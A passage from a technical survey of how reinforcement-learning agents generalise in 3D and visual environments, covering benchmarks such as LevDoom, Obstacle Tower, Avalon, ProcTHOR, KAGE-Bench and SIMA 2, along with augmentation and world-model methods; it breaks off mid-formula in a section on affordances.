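ViZDoom turns the 1993 shooter Doom into an environment where the agent plays from the screen image. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists what researchers can change, including the maps, textures, enemy behaviour and rendering. But little varies unless someone makes new maps. Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Obstacle Tower* that the layouts were fixed and chance affected only how enemies moved and where items appeared. Testing an agent on 100 seeds of such a map therefore doesn't show whether it can handle a new layout.

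Researchers therefore tend to build their own tests. In *From Sparse to Dense* (2025), the agent has to reach a card or a skull in a square room, and the test rooms have wall textures not seen in training. The observations include depth as well as colour. A new texture does not change the distance to the wall, so an agent could cope partly by relying on depth.

*LevDoom* (Tomilin, Dai and colleagues, 2022) turned such changes into a fixed benchmark with four scenarios: defending a position, gathering health kits, hunting enemies and dodging projectiles. Each scenario has five difficulties, numbered 0 to 4. According to the documentation, the changes include textures, obstacles, the size and type of enemies and items, the speed of enemies and the height of the agent's eyes, and higher difficulties combine more of them. The benchmark's *Reinforcement Learning Module* trains DQN, PPO and Rainbow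 (an improved DQN) on difficulties 0 and 1, tests them on the rest and averages over five seeds. Tomilin and colleagues found that popular algorithms failed to cope with the modified environments. Since the harder difficulties can combine new textures with faster enemies, a lower score cannot be attributed to one kind of change.

The Farama Foundation's *Third-party environments* lists LevDoom alongside COOM, a Doom benchmark for learning tasks in sequence. In COOM's "cross-domain" sequences, the scenario and objective stay the same while features such as textures and enemy types change. All of these domains are still within Doom, so their range is far narrower than the term suggests.

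DeepMind Lab, released in 2016, uses the engine of the shooter Quake III Arena and offers a collection of first-person tasks. In *Avalon*, Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) credit it as an early benchmark for mastering several tasks at once. They also name two persistent problems with benchmarks of that generation: agents overfitted by memorising routes, and training on one task helped little with another or even worsened performance on it.

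### Obstacle Tower separates new layouts from a new style

Obstacle Tower was designed to vary both the layout of a building and its appearance. Its camera follows the agent from behind, so it is a third-person game, but the agent faces the same problems of perspective and hidden objects as in a first-person simulator. The agent has to climb a tower of up to 100 floors. For each floor, the generator first creates a mission, such as finding a key, solving a puzzle, unlocking a door and reaching the stairs. It then arranges rooms on a grid to fit the mission and fills them from templates. It also sets the lighting and picks one of five visual themes, such as Ancient or Industrial.

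Juliani and colleagues defined three tests. The easiest uses a tower the agent has trained on. For "weak generalisation" the agent trains on 100 towers and is scored on five new ones. "Strong generalisation" adds a visual theme that it has never seen. Fifteen employees of Unity, the company behind the game, also played, with their first five minutes counting as practice. These were the average numbers of floors completed in 2019:

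| Player | Fixed tower | New towers | New towers, new theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |
| Rainbow, trained on one tower | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on 100 towers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| PPO, trained on one tower | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| PPO, trained on 100 towers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The Rainbow agent trained on a single tower did best on that tower but lost nearly all of its performance on a new one, most likely because it had memorised the route. Training on 100 towers helped Rainbow with new layouts but hardly at all with the new theme. People also did worse in the new theme, but they still completed more than nine floors. The agents had trained with a dense reward, which also gave credit for doors, keys and puzzles, because they learned little from the sparse version.

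Unity then held a public contest. According to Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release*, the winner, Alex Nichol, averaged 19.4 floors on unseen towers. His agent first learned to imitate human players and then improved through reinforcement learning. That is a large improvement on 3.4 floors, but Unity left unseen themes out of the contest because its own agents had failed so badly on them. The winning score is therefore evidence of generalisation to new layouts only.

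Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020), in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, measured the effects of layout and theme in one experiment. They trained a PPO agent on 100 towers in three themes and tested it on five new towers in all five themes, with every tower limited to ten floors. Averaged over three training runs, the agent reached floor 8.66 on the training towers, about floor 6 on new towers in familiar themes, and floors 1.15 and 0.93 in the two new themes. New layouts lowered the average by fewer than three floors, and a new theme lowered it by about five more.

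The first five floors contain no special puzzles, so an agent stuck on floor 1 has failed at something basic, such as recognising the way out. But a theme changes the shapes of objects as well as their textures and lighting, and the experiment doesn't show which of these confused the agent. Difficulty also varied among the themes the agent had trained in. In tests on three unseen towers, it solved a key puzzle that needs two precise jumps in 30% of attempts in the Industrial theme and 33% in the Modern theme, but never in the Ancient theme.

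Three training runs is a small sample, but the simulator is slow. It ran at 43 steps per second on Pleines and colleagues' machine, compared with 5,375 for Procgen's CoinRun. The code has been open since August 2019. The scores above come from agents of 2019 and 2020, so they are weak evidence of how a current agent would perform.

### Avalon varies the skill instead of the scenery

Albrecht and colleagues built Avalon around a single aim, to find food and survive. The reward is the change in the agent's energy, and only eating raises energy, so the reward is sparse in practice. Each of the 20 tasks has its own world generator, which shapes the land so that the agent needs certain skills to reach the food. In the "jump" task, for example, the generator puts the food beyond a chasm that the agent can cross at only one point. Sixteen tasks require one basic skill each, and four combine several.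 The physics, actions and reward are the same in all of them, so training on the sixteen and testing on the four is a fairly clean test of whether an agent can combine skills it learned separately.

The evaluation uses 50 fixed worlds per task, or 1,000 in all. Thirty-two volunteers played them with virtual-reality headsets for a total of about 215 hours, with at least five people in each world. A score of 1 equals the average human result and 0 equals an agent that acts at random. The best baseline used IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of the environment at once, and trained for 500 million steps on the sixteen basic tasks:

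| Task | IMPALA's score (people = 1) |
|---|---|
| Eat food within reach | 0.731 |
| Scramble over rough ground | 0.576 |
| Hunt moving prey | 0.129 |
| Open doors | 0.101 |
| Throw | 0.000 |
| Navigate past several obstacles | 0.040 |
| Find food that may be out of sight | 0.013 |
| Average of 16 basic tasks | 0.274 |
| Average of 4 combined tasks | 0.042 |

No agent saw the same training world twice, so agents had no small set of worlds to overfit. Their low scores on basic tasks therefore come mainly from a failure to learn the skills. Training began with easy worlds and moved to harder ones as the agent improved. Without this curriculum, the same algorithm scored essentially zero after 50 million steps.

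Agents trained only on the basic tasks did at least as well on the combined tasks as agents trained on all 20. This could be a sign that skills transfer to new combinations, but the evidence is weak because the scores are so close to zero.

The benchmark's designers kept the colours and models of trees, food and animals fixed, and gave the agent depth images and information about its own movements and hands. A high score would be evidence that an agent can handle new terrain and new combinations of obstacles, but not that it can recognise food that looks different. Some agents learned to open doors by jumping while holding the latch instead of lifting it, so an agent that scores by opening a door may not have learned how a latch works.

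Avalon's scores are from 2022. Imbue, the company that built the benchmark, reports on its *Avalon* page that well-tuned PPO agents later did reasonably well on the more basic tasks, while most algorithms still struggled with the complex ones. Imbue now concentrates on agents that work in code editors and browsers, and plans few new features for Avalon.

### Scanned houses and generated houses

Robotics researchers often want simulated homes. AI2-THOR provides rooms made by artists, where an agent can pick up, open or switch on objects. Habitat loads 3D scans of real buildings, which look more realistic, but in the original version nothing in them could move. Both kinds of scene take a lot of work to make. Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), in *ProcTHOR*, counted 120 scenes in AI2-iTHOR, the single-room part of AI2-THOR, and 1,000 in HM3D, a large set of scans for Habitat. Habitat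 2.0 added movable objects but had only 105 layouts.

ProcTHOR automatically generates houses for AI2-THOR from a specification such as one bedroom, one bathroom, a kitchen and a living room. It draws an outer wall, divides the interior into rooms, and adds doors and lights. Then it furnishes the rooms from a library of 1,633 objects in 108 categories, with rules that keep fridges against walls and sofas out of bathrooms. Finally, it chooses colours and materials. Deitke and colleagues generated 10,000 houses in an hour on one workstation, and kept another 2,000 for validation and testing. They also divided the objects between training and test houses, so a test house can contain a chair the agent has never seen.

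To measure the value of extra houses, they trained agents to find a named kind of object, such as a television, in 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 houses. Each agent trained until it succeeded in 80% of its training episodes. They then tested it in four other sets of scenes with no further training:

| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | HM3D | AI2-iTHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3% | 8.5% | 1.6% | 28.7% |
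| 100 | 18.6% | 20.9% | 10.4% | 42.0% |
| 1,000 | 17.2% | 33.1% | 4.7% | 53.0% |
| 10,000 | 27.0% | 44.5% | 9.7% | 64.9% |

ArchitecTHOR is a set of ten artist-designed houses used only for testing, and RoboTHOR is a set of apartments with wall panels. All the agents had reached the same training success, so differences in the table are differences in transfer. In RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR, every increase in the number of training houses helped a great deal. The pattern is less regular in ArchitecTHOR and HM3D, and on HM3D, 100 houses did slightly better than 10,000. Deitke and colleagues give no range over repeated training runs, so the dips at 1,000 houses may be due to chance.

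HM3D is also the only one of the four that consists of scans. The main ProcTHOR agent, which had trained with extra variation in materials, succeeded in only 9% of episodes there, but in 53% after further training on HM3D's own scenes. Training in generated houses gave the agent a good start on scanned buildings but did not prepare it to work in them immediately. The low initial success rate could be due to the look of the scans or to the size of HM3D's houses, which are mostly large.

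These agents did not learn to see from ProcTHOR alone, because their image-processing network came from CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained agents in one scanned castle in Habitat and tested them in ten versions with different appearance and lighting. The best of the methods they compared also used a pretrained network, in this case one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Comparisons in these simulators need to keep such pretraining the same, or researchers may mistake its benefits for those of the generated houses.

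The table below compares the environments by what their usual tests hold back.

| Environment | What varies | What the test holds out | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniworld | whatever the designer randomises | the experimenter's choice | unlimited |
| ViZDoom | enemies and items, unless someone edits the map | the experimenter's choice | fixed maps plus custom ones |
| LevDoom | textures, obstacles, enemies, items, eye height | difficulties 2 to 4 | 4 scenarios at 5 difficulties |
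| Obstacle Tower | floor plans, rooms, lighting, theme | 5 towers, and a theme in the strict test | 100 training towers |
| Avalon | terrain, obstacles, animals, food | 1,000 worlds, and 4 combined tasks in one protocol | unlimited for training |
| ProcTHOR | floor plans, furniture, materials, lighting | new houses and objects, or other simulators | 10,000 training houses |
| Habitat with HM3D | the building | unseen buildings | 1,000 scans |

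### A navigator that cannot see

Success at navigating unfamiliar houses from camera images may not show that an agent has learned something general about what houses look like. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested how much of this success depends on vision by training agents without cameras in Habitat. The task was point-goal navigation, in which the target is a position such as five metres north and two metres west of the start. The agents received only the target's coordinates and their own position and heading, along with a reward for getting closer and for arriving.

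In houses they had never visited, the blind agents reached the target in 95.1 ± 1.3% of episodes. An earlier agent with a depth camera reached it in 94.0%, but it had trained on a larger set of houses, so the comparison is not controlled. The results still show that agents can succeed at this task without sight.

Sight does seem to help with finding a short route. The usual measure is success weighted by path length, or SPL:

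$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

N is the number of episodes. For episode i, S is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓ is the length of the shortest route and p is the length of the route taken. An agent that walks 16 metres to a target 10 metres away scores 0.625 for that episode. The blind agents had an SPL of 62.9%, compared with 83.0% for the agent with a depth camera, a difference that success rates alone would not show.

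The blind agents mostly followed walls and relied heavily on memory. Without it, their success fell to nearly zero. Their performance improved as their memory was extended to about 1,000 past steps, during which an agent travels 89 metres on average. They had no collision sensor either, but could infer a collision when they tried to move forward and their position did not change as expected. Wijmans and colleagues could tell from an agent's internal state, with 98% accuracy, whether its last action had caused a collision.

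Researchers recovered rough floor plans from the blind agents' memories. When they copied one agent's memory into a second agent after the first had completed a route, the second agent took shortcuts and left out the first one's detours. The blind agents had therefore learned something general about moving through buildings that did not depend on appearance.

By contrast, an agent trained in only one house, with coordinates that stayed the same between episodes, memorised the shortest routes. It succeeded every time in that house and never in a new one. The variety of training episodes therefore affected how well an agent generalised, even though the agent could see none of that variety.

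A claim about visual generalisation needs a blind baseline, which is an agent with the same network, memory, reward and training that receives a blank image. This agent must be trained blind from the start, because blanking the image only at test time shows whether a sighted agent has come to depend on its camera, not whether the task can be solved without one. If the blind agent succeeds in 95% of episodes and the sighted one in 96%, the camera contributes very little to that success, however unfamiliar the test houses look.

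Blindness should be a greater handicap in ProcTHOR's task, because the agent isn't told where the television is. A blind agent might still do better than expected by wandering through every room, and only training a blind baseline would show how much better. For an agent that receives depth as well as colour, as in Avalon, a second baseline given only depth would separate the benefit of knowing a scene's shape from that of recognising what is in it.

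### Generalist agents in unfamiliar games

The agents in most of these benchmarks learned to act within one simulator. Since 2024, Google DeepMind has been training agents called SIMA to play many 3D games from the screen image, with a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a version based on the small Gemini model Flash-Lite. This agent learned first from recordings of people playing and then from reinforcement learning, in three research environments and seven commercial games. It receives written instructions such as "gather wood" but has no access to the game's internal state.

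The held-out tests used two games absent from this training. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024. The other was Minecraft, with 50 kinds of task and 15 random starting configurations for each. The original SIMA completed only two kinds of Minecraft task, fighting a spider and harvesting dirt. Harvesting dirt shows why a blind baseline is useful, since it takes little more than looking down and holding a mouse button. SIMA 2 completed 26 kinds, though this count does not show that it was reliable at any of them. Its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than the original's in both games.

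To judge how hard the tests were, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. Given written instructions for the controls, they succeeded on about 19% of first attempts at a sample of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% at a sample of 25 ASKA tasks. The team considers SIMA 2 close to such beginners, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed to explore well. People also learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks, after which they no longer counted as beginners.

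Like the language models that play NetHack in BALROG, SIMA 2 very probably has some prior knowledge of Minecraft, and the SIMA Team chose the game partly to test whether the agent could use that knowledge. ASKA is the stricter test because it is much newer. Neither game isolates a visual shift, because the graphics, menus, objects and rules all change together.

Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of automatically scored tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. These low scores indicate that most of SIMA 2's success in those environments depended on learning to act in them. They do not show how much gameplay training and knowledge from Gemini's original training each contributed in the unseen games.

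SIMA 2 later improved at ASKA without human demonstrations by practising a fixed set of tasks while another Gemini model graded its attempts. After several rounds, its scores passed the grader's threshold for success across the whole set. Because SIMA 2 had then trained in ASKA, only its scores from before the practice are evidence of zero-shot generalisation.

The SIMA Team also placed SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive scene from a description or picture. SIMA 2 could walk to places it was told to find in both natural and urban scenes, although it had trained only in games and research simulators. The team gives examples but no success rate. Newly generated worlds are attractive as tests because they cannot have appeared in the agent's training data. However, Genie 3 has no conventional game engine recording where each object is, so a program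 cannot look up whether the agent has arrived.

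## Changing only how the scene looks

SIMA 2's tests changed the graphics along with everything else. Isolating the effect of appearance requires a simulator that can change its renderer (φ in the formal description of a family of levels) while keeping the rules and rewards the same. For example, it could turn the walls of the red-ball room blue and change nothing else.

A new look can then lower an agent's score only by making the agent act differently in situations it used to handle. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *KAGE-Bench* and build a benchmark on it.

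### How a new look changes behaviour

A trained policy π gives the probability of each action a for an image o. A renderer with visual settings ξ gives the probability of each image in a state s. Together they determine how likely the agent is to take each action in each state:

$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_{o} \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(o \mid s)$$

Here O_ξ(o|s) is the chance that the renderer draws image o in state s. Cherepanov and colleagues call π_ξ the induced state policy.

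An invented platform game has two states, one with a step ahead of the character and one with clear ground. The renderer draws a bright image when a flickering lamp is on and a dim image when it is off. The policy always jumps at a step in a bright image, jumps at a step in a dim image 20% of the time, and never jumps on clear ground. The lamp is on 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test.

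| State | Chance of jumping in training | Chance of jumping in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Step ahead | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 |
| Clear ground | 0 | 0 |

If the course has three steps and the agent gets one chance at each, it finishes 78% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test, even though the network's weights are the same and the steps are no higher.

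According to the theorem, running the image policy under settings ξ produces the same distribution of states and actions as running π_ξ in a game where the agent sees the state directly. This is because an image can influence the future only through the action the agent chooses. Changing ξ can therefore change a score calculated from states and actions, such as return or success rate, only by changing π_ξ.

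The theorem assumes a policy without memory, and the formula also assumes that the renderer draws a fresh image at every step. If a game picks one background for a whole episode, each background needs its own induced policy, and the averaging is over episodes. Under these assumptions, an experimenter can use the theorem to identify the cause of a lower score, but needs an experiment to find out which changes of appearance will lower it.

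### Thirty-four pairs in one platform game

KAGE-Bench uses a side-view game in which a character runs to the right over platforms of varying height. The agent receives a single 128×128-pixel colour image and chooses among the eight combinations of left, right and jump. An episode lasts 500 steps and counts as a success if the character travels 490 units, nearly the distance covered in a perfect run.

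The game has 93 settings, some of which control gravity and other physics. The benchmark keeps the rules fixed by using 34 pairs of training and test versions, each differing in only one visual setting. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained a PPO agent with a small image network for 25 million steps, with ten seeds, and regularly tested it on both versions. The game can simulate up to 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor, but full training ran at about 52,000 steps per second. The whole benchmark took about 500 processor-hours.

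The success rates below average the best value that each run reached during training, a choice that tends to flatter the results.

| Visual factor | Pairs | Training success | Test success | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 87% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 81% |
| Platform colour | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 63% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53% |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 31% |
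| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21% |

Filters change the whole image, for example its brightness or hue, and lighting effects add lamps to the scene. The benchmark's name for the platform-colour factor, "layout", is misleading because the factor's only pair changes the platforms from cyan to red without moving them.

The effects within a single factor vary widely, which the averages don't show. Among the distractors, a crowd of other characters in 27 designs did not measurably reduce success, but seven moving shapes that matched the agent's own shape and colour cut it from 0.75 to 0.06. Changing the agent from teal to pink reduced success much less, from 0.99 to 0.85, perhaps because nothing else on the screen resembled it.

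Backgrounds divide even more sharply, according to what the agent saw in training:

| Training background | Test background | Training success | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | random noise | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Black | purple | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Black | 128 pictures | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Red, green or blue | purple, lime or indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| One picture | another picture | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Three pictures | another picture | 0.77 | 0.78 |

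When the background changed from black to purple, the agent's success fell by 92%, but an agent trained on three background pictures showed no measurable drop on a new one. In a version of the same test with a skeleton as the character, the agent scored 0.97 in training and 0.98 in the test. Across all ten background pairs, agents trained on plain black averaged 0.03 in the test and the others averaged 0.83, so the overall average of 0.42 is not representative of either group.

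Training with even one background picture removed most of the loss, so the number of backgrounds seems to matter less than whether the agent has had to ignore any. Against pure black, a crude rule such as "anything bright is a platform or a character" works perfectly, and nothing in training favours a better one.

Cherepanov and colleagues also tested a fixed policy that presses right and jump at every step without using the screen. It succeeded in 59% of episodes, more than the trained agents' average test success on every factor except the agent's appearance. As with the blind navigators in Habitat, success alone does not show that an agent uses vision. Each jump subtracts 10 points, so 500 jumps subtract 5,000, and the policy's average return was about −5,000. Trained agents averaged between −9 and −581 in familiar conditions. An agent in this game needs vision mainly to choose when to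 jump, so return is needed alongside success to show whether it does. Return alone is also insufficient, because the reward for moving forward can hide a failure to finish.

### Would another game rank the changes the same way?

Filters reduced success the most and a new background reduced it moderately, but this ranking may depend on how strong each change was chosen to be. One filter sets the contrast to 128, where the normal value is 1, and another rotates the hue by 180 degrees, the maximum. A milder filter, which draws the image in blocks three pixels wide, reduced success by only 34%. A rotated hue and a purple background have no common scale of strength. Training an agent under each filter would at least show whether the altered image still contains enough information to play.

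Cherepanov and colleagues also chose the pairs by using a PPO agent to find changes that caused a range of performance losses, and they warn that a different agent might rank the factors differently. Their single game is stylised, has fixed rules and shows the world from the side, so it cannot test changes of perspective. Adding obstacles or double jumps would be easy, but would create a new benchmark in which visual and other difficulties could interact.

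An older benchmark, *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), produced a different ranking. It modifies the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of physics tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk or balancing a pole on a cart. It changes the colours of objects, moves the camera and replaces the background with videos. Each change has an adjustable strength between 0 and 1, and can either stay fixed or vary during an episode.

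Agents trained in the ordinary scenes coped best with new colours. The best methods lost half their score at a colour strength of 0.6, at a camera strength of 0.2, or when a background video made up less than a tenth of the blend. These results make any general ranking of visual changes doubtful. They do not strictly contradict KAGE-Bench, because recolouring objects is a different change from filtering the whole image, and the two scales are arbitrary.

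Stone and colleagues also trained and tested agents with mild distractions of each kind, separately and together. For QT-Opt, a robot-control algorithm, trained on randomly cropped images, moving cameras left 80% of the normal score, changing colours 97% and moving backgrounds 87%. If these effects were independent, all three together would leave 80% × 97% × 87%, or 68%, but the actual figure was 42%. The same pattern held for every method and setting they compared. One-factor tests like KAGE-Bench are good for finding causes, but multiplying their results would underestimate the damage in a real room, where the lighting, camera and furniture may all be different.

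The best average score was more than 800 in the ordinary scenes, but at the next level of difficulty, with moving distractions, it was only 103. A blind baseline, whose camera faced away from the task, did almost as well as that.

### Benchmarks that cover more ground

The DMControl Generalization Benchmark uses the same physics tasks but a simpler setup, in which the agent trains in one fixed scene and is scored in scenes with random colours or video backgrounds. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, made easy and hard versions of both. The easy videos replace only the sky, and the hard ones replace everything behind the agent, including the floor. The random colours change the floor, the background and the agent together, so the benchmark cannot show which of these changes caused a drop in score.

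RL-ViGen covers five domains: indoor navigation, driving, walking robots, robot arms and robot hands. Yuan and colleagues vary the appearance, lighting and camera, but also the structure of the scene and the robot's body. A driving agent trained on motorways is tested on tunnels and roundabouts in heavy rain, and an agent trained to control one robot arm has to use another. Changing the structure or the body alters what actions do, so the theorem about induced policies no longer applies. A driving agent's poor score could come from bad vision or from the wrong driving habits.

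| Benchmark | Task | What changes | Do the rules stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAGE-Bench | one platform game | six visual factors, one at a time | yes |
| Distracting Control Suite | six physics tasks | colours, camera and background, alone or together | yes |
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | five physics tasks | all colours together, or the background | yes |
| RL-ViGen | five domains | appearance, lighting, camera, scene structure, robot body | not for scene structure or robot body |
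| Sliding Puzzles Gym | a sliding-tile puzzle | the picture on the tiles | yes |

Yuan and colleagues compared eight algorithms on RL-ViGen's broad set of tasks, with five random seeds each, and found no best method overall. Different methods performed best in the castle scene, in driving and under new camera angles. None performed well with new road structures or new robot arms. A method's lead on one physics suite may therefore be specific to that suite.

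### A picture the agent cannot ignore

In all of these visual tests, a perfect agent could ignore whatever had changed. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the agent can't do that. The environment is a puzzle with eight sliding tiles and one gap, and each tile shows part of a photograph. The agent sees the scrambled photograph and has to restore it. The moves and rewards stay the same, and the experimenters vary only the number of photographs in the training pool.

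A larger pool of photographs made learning slower. PPO needed 1.75 million steps to reach 80% success with one photograph and 9.73 million with ten, close to the 10 million limit. PPO failed with 20, and SAC failed with 50. DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict how its environment will change, still learned with 50 and made some progress with 100.

All three almost never succeeded on photographs from outside the pool, even after training on 100 photographs. The occasional successes probably came from puzzles that started out nearly solved. Even recoloured copies of the training photographs were difficult. A SAC agent trained on ten photographs solved 46% of the recoloured puzzles, and a PPO agent solved 34%.

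Three pictures were enough in KAGE-Bench, but the platform agent only had to learn that the background was irrelevant. The puzzle agent has to work out where each piece of an unfamiliar photograph belongs, which a person does by matching edges and knowing what dogs and houses look like. In training, the agents could succeed by memorising where each piece went, and apparently they did. With enough photographs, memorisation stopped working, but the agents still didn't learn the general skill. In early experiments with 10,000 to 20,000 photographs, DreamerV3 learned no useful policy.

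Advice to train on more varied images therefore needs qualifying, because agents learn what to ignore from varied images more easily than they learn to interpret something new.

### Altering the training images

The easiest way to add variety is augmentation, which alters the images the agent learns from. In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) packaged it as a module for existing algorithms and improved test scores on several Procgen games. The idea is that if the right action is the same before and after the alteration, the network will learn to ignore whatever the alteration changes.

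Hansen and Wang distinguish weak from strong augmentation. Weak augmentation, such as cropping the image slightly differently each time, mainly speeds up learning. Strong augmentation, such as blending the scene with an unrelated photograph, improves generalisation more but can disrupt training. In their walking task with video backgrounds, an agent trained with cropping alone scored 606. Adding images passed through a layer of random weights, which distorts colours and textures, lowered the score to 169, while blending in photographs raised it to 718.

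One cause of the trouble is how algorithms such as SAC learn. They adjust their estimate of the future return towards a target that is itself an estimate, and heavy distortion makes both unreliable. The SVEA method calculates the target from the original image and trains the network to predict the same value from the altered one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that SVEA clearly outperforms a method without this protection on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark.

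In KAGE-Bench, augmentation failed even on the training version of the game. Cherepanov and colleagues tried several established methods on the hardest pairs. Four of them, including SVEA and PPO with random cropping and resizing, never learned the game, with training success rates of about 0.01. This is probably because the game depends on exact positions. To time a jump, the agent has to judge the distance to the next edge on the screen. Cropping and resizing changes that distance and sometimes removes the character from the image.

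The best evidence for this explanation is that PPO learned perfectly with a different augmentation, which covers random patches of the image with colour but moves nothing. The evidence against the other three methods is weaker because they use different learning algorithms and separate software. Coloured patches also raised test success on seven of the eight hardest pairs, for example from 0.06 to 0.34 with the seven lookalike shapes. On the eighth pair, where the platforms turn from cyan to red, success fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

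Augmentation works best when it changes only features that are irrelevant to the task. In the sliding puzzle, randomly swapping colour channels and sometimes removing colour cut the training SAC needed for ten photographs from 2.03 to 0.82 million steps. But in the red-ball room, the same changes could make the red ball look green and teach the agent to ignore colour, the only feature that separates the target from the ball it should avoid.

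### Matching features and borrowing them

Strong augmentation need not touch the policy's own training. In Hansen and Wang's method, SODA, the policy learns only from ordinary images (apart from slight cropping). A separate exercise trains the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The encoder receives an altered image, and an extra layer tries to predict the features of the original. A consistency loss measures the error:

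$$L = \left\lVert \frac{\hat z}{\lVert \hat z \rVert} - \frac{z^\star}{\lVert z^\star \rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

Here ẑ is the prediction from the altered image and z* is the feature vector of the original. Dividing each by its length makes the loss depend only on their directions. A slowly updated copy of the encoder produces z*, which keeps the target steady. The loss is small when the encoder keeps what the two images share, such as the position of a leg, and discards what the alteration added.

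SODA scored 635 with the random-weight distortion that had reduced the walking score to 169, and 768 with blended photographs. A policy that learned directly from the blended images scored 718. Separating the two kinds of training therefore helps most when the augmentation is disruptive. After training with blended photographs, SODA also did well on random colours, which look nothing like the photographs. Hansen and Wang still found a large gap on most tasks when videos replaced the whole background.

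Another remedy is to start with an encoder already trained on photographs. PIE-G, which uses an ImageNet encoder, did best in both RL-ViGen's castle and the robot-hand tests. It did less well in driving, where dark and rainy scenes contain little of the fine detail found in its training photographs. The best method there was SRM, which randomly removes coarse or fine detail from the training images so that the policy cannot depend on any one level of detail.

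A third method, SGQN, identifies which pixels influence the agent's decisions and trains the agent to decide from those alone. It was the only method that still worked in the robot-hand tasks when the camera angle changed a lot, but it did poorly in the castle and on the road. Yuan and colleagues suggest that SGQN depends on seeing the agent's own body, which a first-person camera does not show.

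Pretraining helped little on the sliding puzzle, evidently because recognising what is in a photograph is not enough to work out where its pieces go. An encoder trained on other kinds of pictures reduced the training PPO needed with one photograph from 1.75 to 1.34 million steps, but made almost no difference with ten photographs.

### World models and VIGOR

Some agents learn a world model, which predicts how the features of the scene will change after each action, and use it to plan or practise. These agents need much less interaction with the simulator. However, if a strange background distorts the features of the first image, the model bases its next prediction on those distorted features and each later prediction on the one before, so errors can grow. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this growth.

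Their method applies a slight random shift to every image in a training batch and also blends a photograph into half of them. The world model predicts several steps ahead from this mixture, and each prediction has to match the features of the real later image with only the slight shift. A second loss, adapted from SODA, keeps the features of the two kinds of image close together.

Park and colleagues trained agents in clean scenes and tested them under seven kinds of visual change, using RL-ViGen's procedure and ten run seeds. The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite and from Robosuite, a simulator of robot arms. These are average returns over all the changes:

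| Method | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, the world model VIGOR builds on | 599 | 40 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| SRM, the best earlier method | 752 | 92 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 768 | 98 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 778 | 132 |

The gain over the unprotected world models is large on both sets of tasks. The lead over SRM is only 3.4% on the Control Suite. On Robosuite it is 44%, but it falls to 16% when the average includes only the middle half of the scores, and the confidence intervals then overlap. A few very good results probably account for much of the 44% lead.

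On two Robosuite tasks, removing the loss on predictions cut the agent's score to 46% of the full method's, and removing the loss on features cut it to 88%, so protecting the encoder alone was not enough for an agent that plans ahead. On two Control Suite tasks, applying only the strong augmentation to every image cut the score to 48%, which is consistent with Hansen and Wang's finding that such augmentation can disrupt training.

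The full method's average return on the two Robosuite tasks fell from 332 under the easy visual changes to 146 under the extreme ones. The method also struggles when the camera rotates. Blending in photographs leaves every object in place, so the agent gets no practice seeing the scene from another angle. The slight shifts move the image, but they could interfere with the timing of jumps in a game like the one in KAGE-Bench.

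## New objects and changed functions: testing affordances

A new background or filter changes how a scene looks but not what the agent can do in it. The agent also has to know what it can do with objects. An experimenter can test this by introducing an unfamiliar object that works like a familiar one, or by changing how a familiar object works.

### What counts as an affordance

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for an action that an environment makes possible for a particular creature. Water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal, and a surface at the right height affords sitting whatever its shape or colour. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) defines the idea for reinforcement learning.

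Their definition begins with an intent, which is the result an action should have. For action a in state s, the intent I_a(s) gives the desired probabilities of each next state, while P(·|s,a) gives the actual ones. The action achieves its intent, to within a tolerance ε, if

$$d\big(I_a(s),\,P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \varepsilon, \qquad d(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

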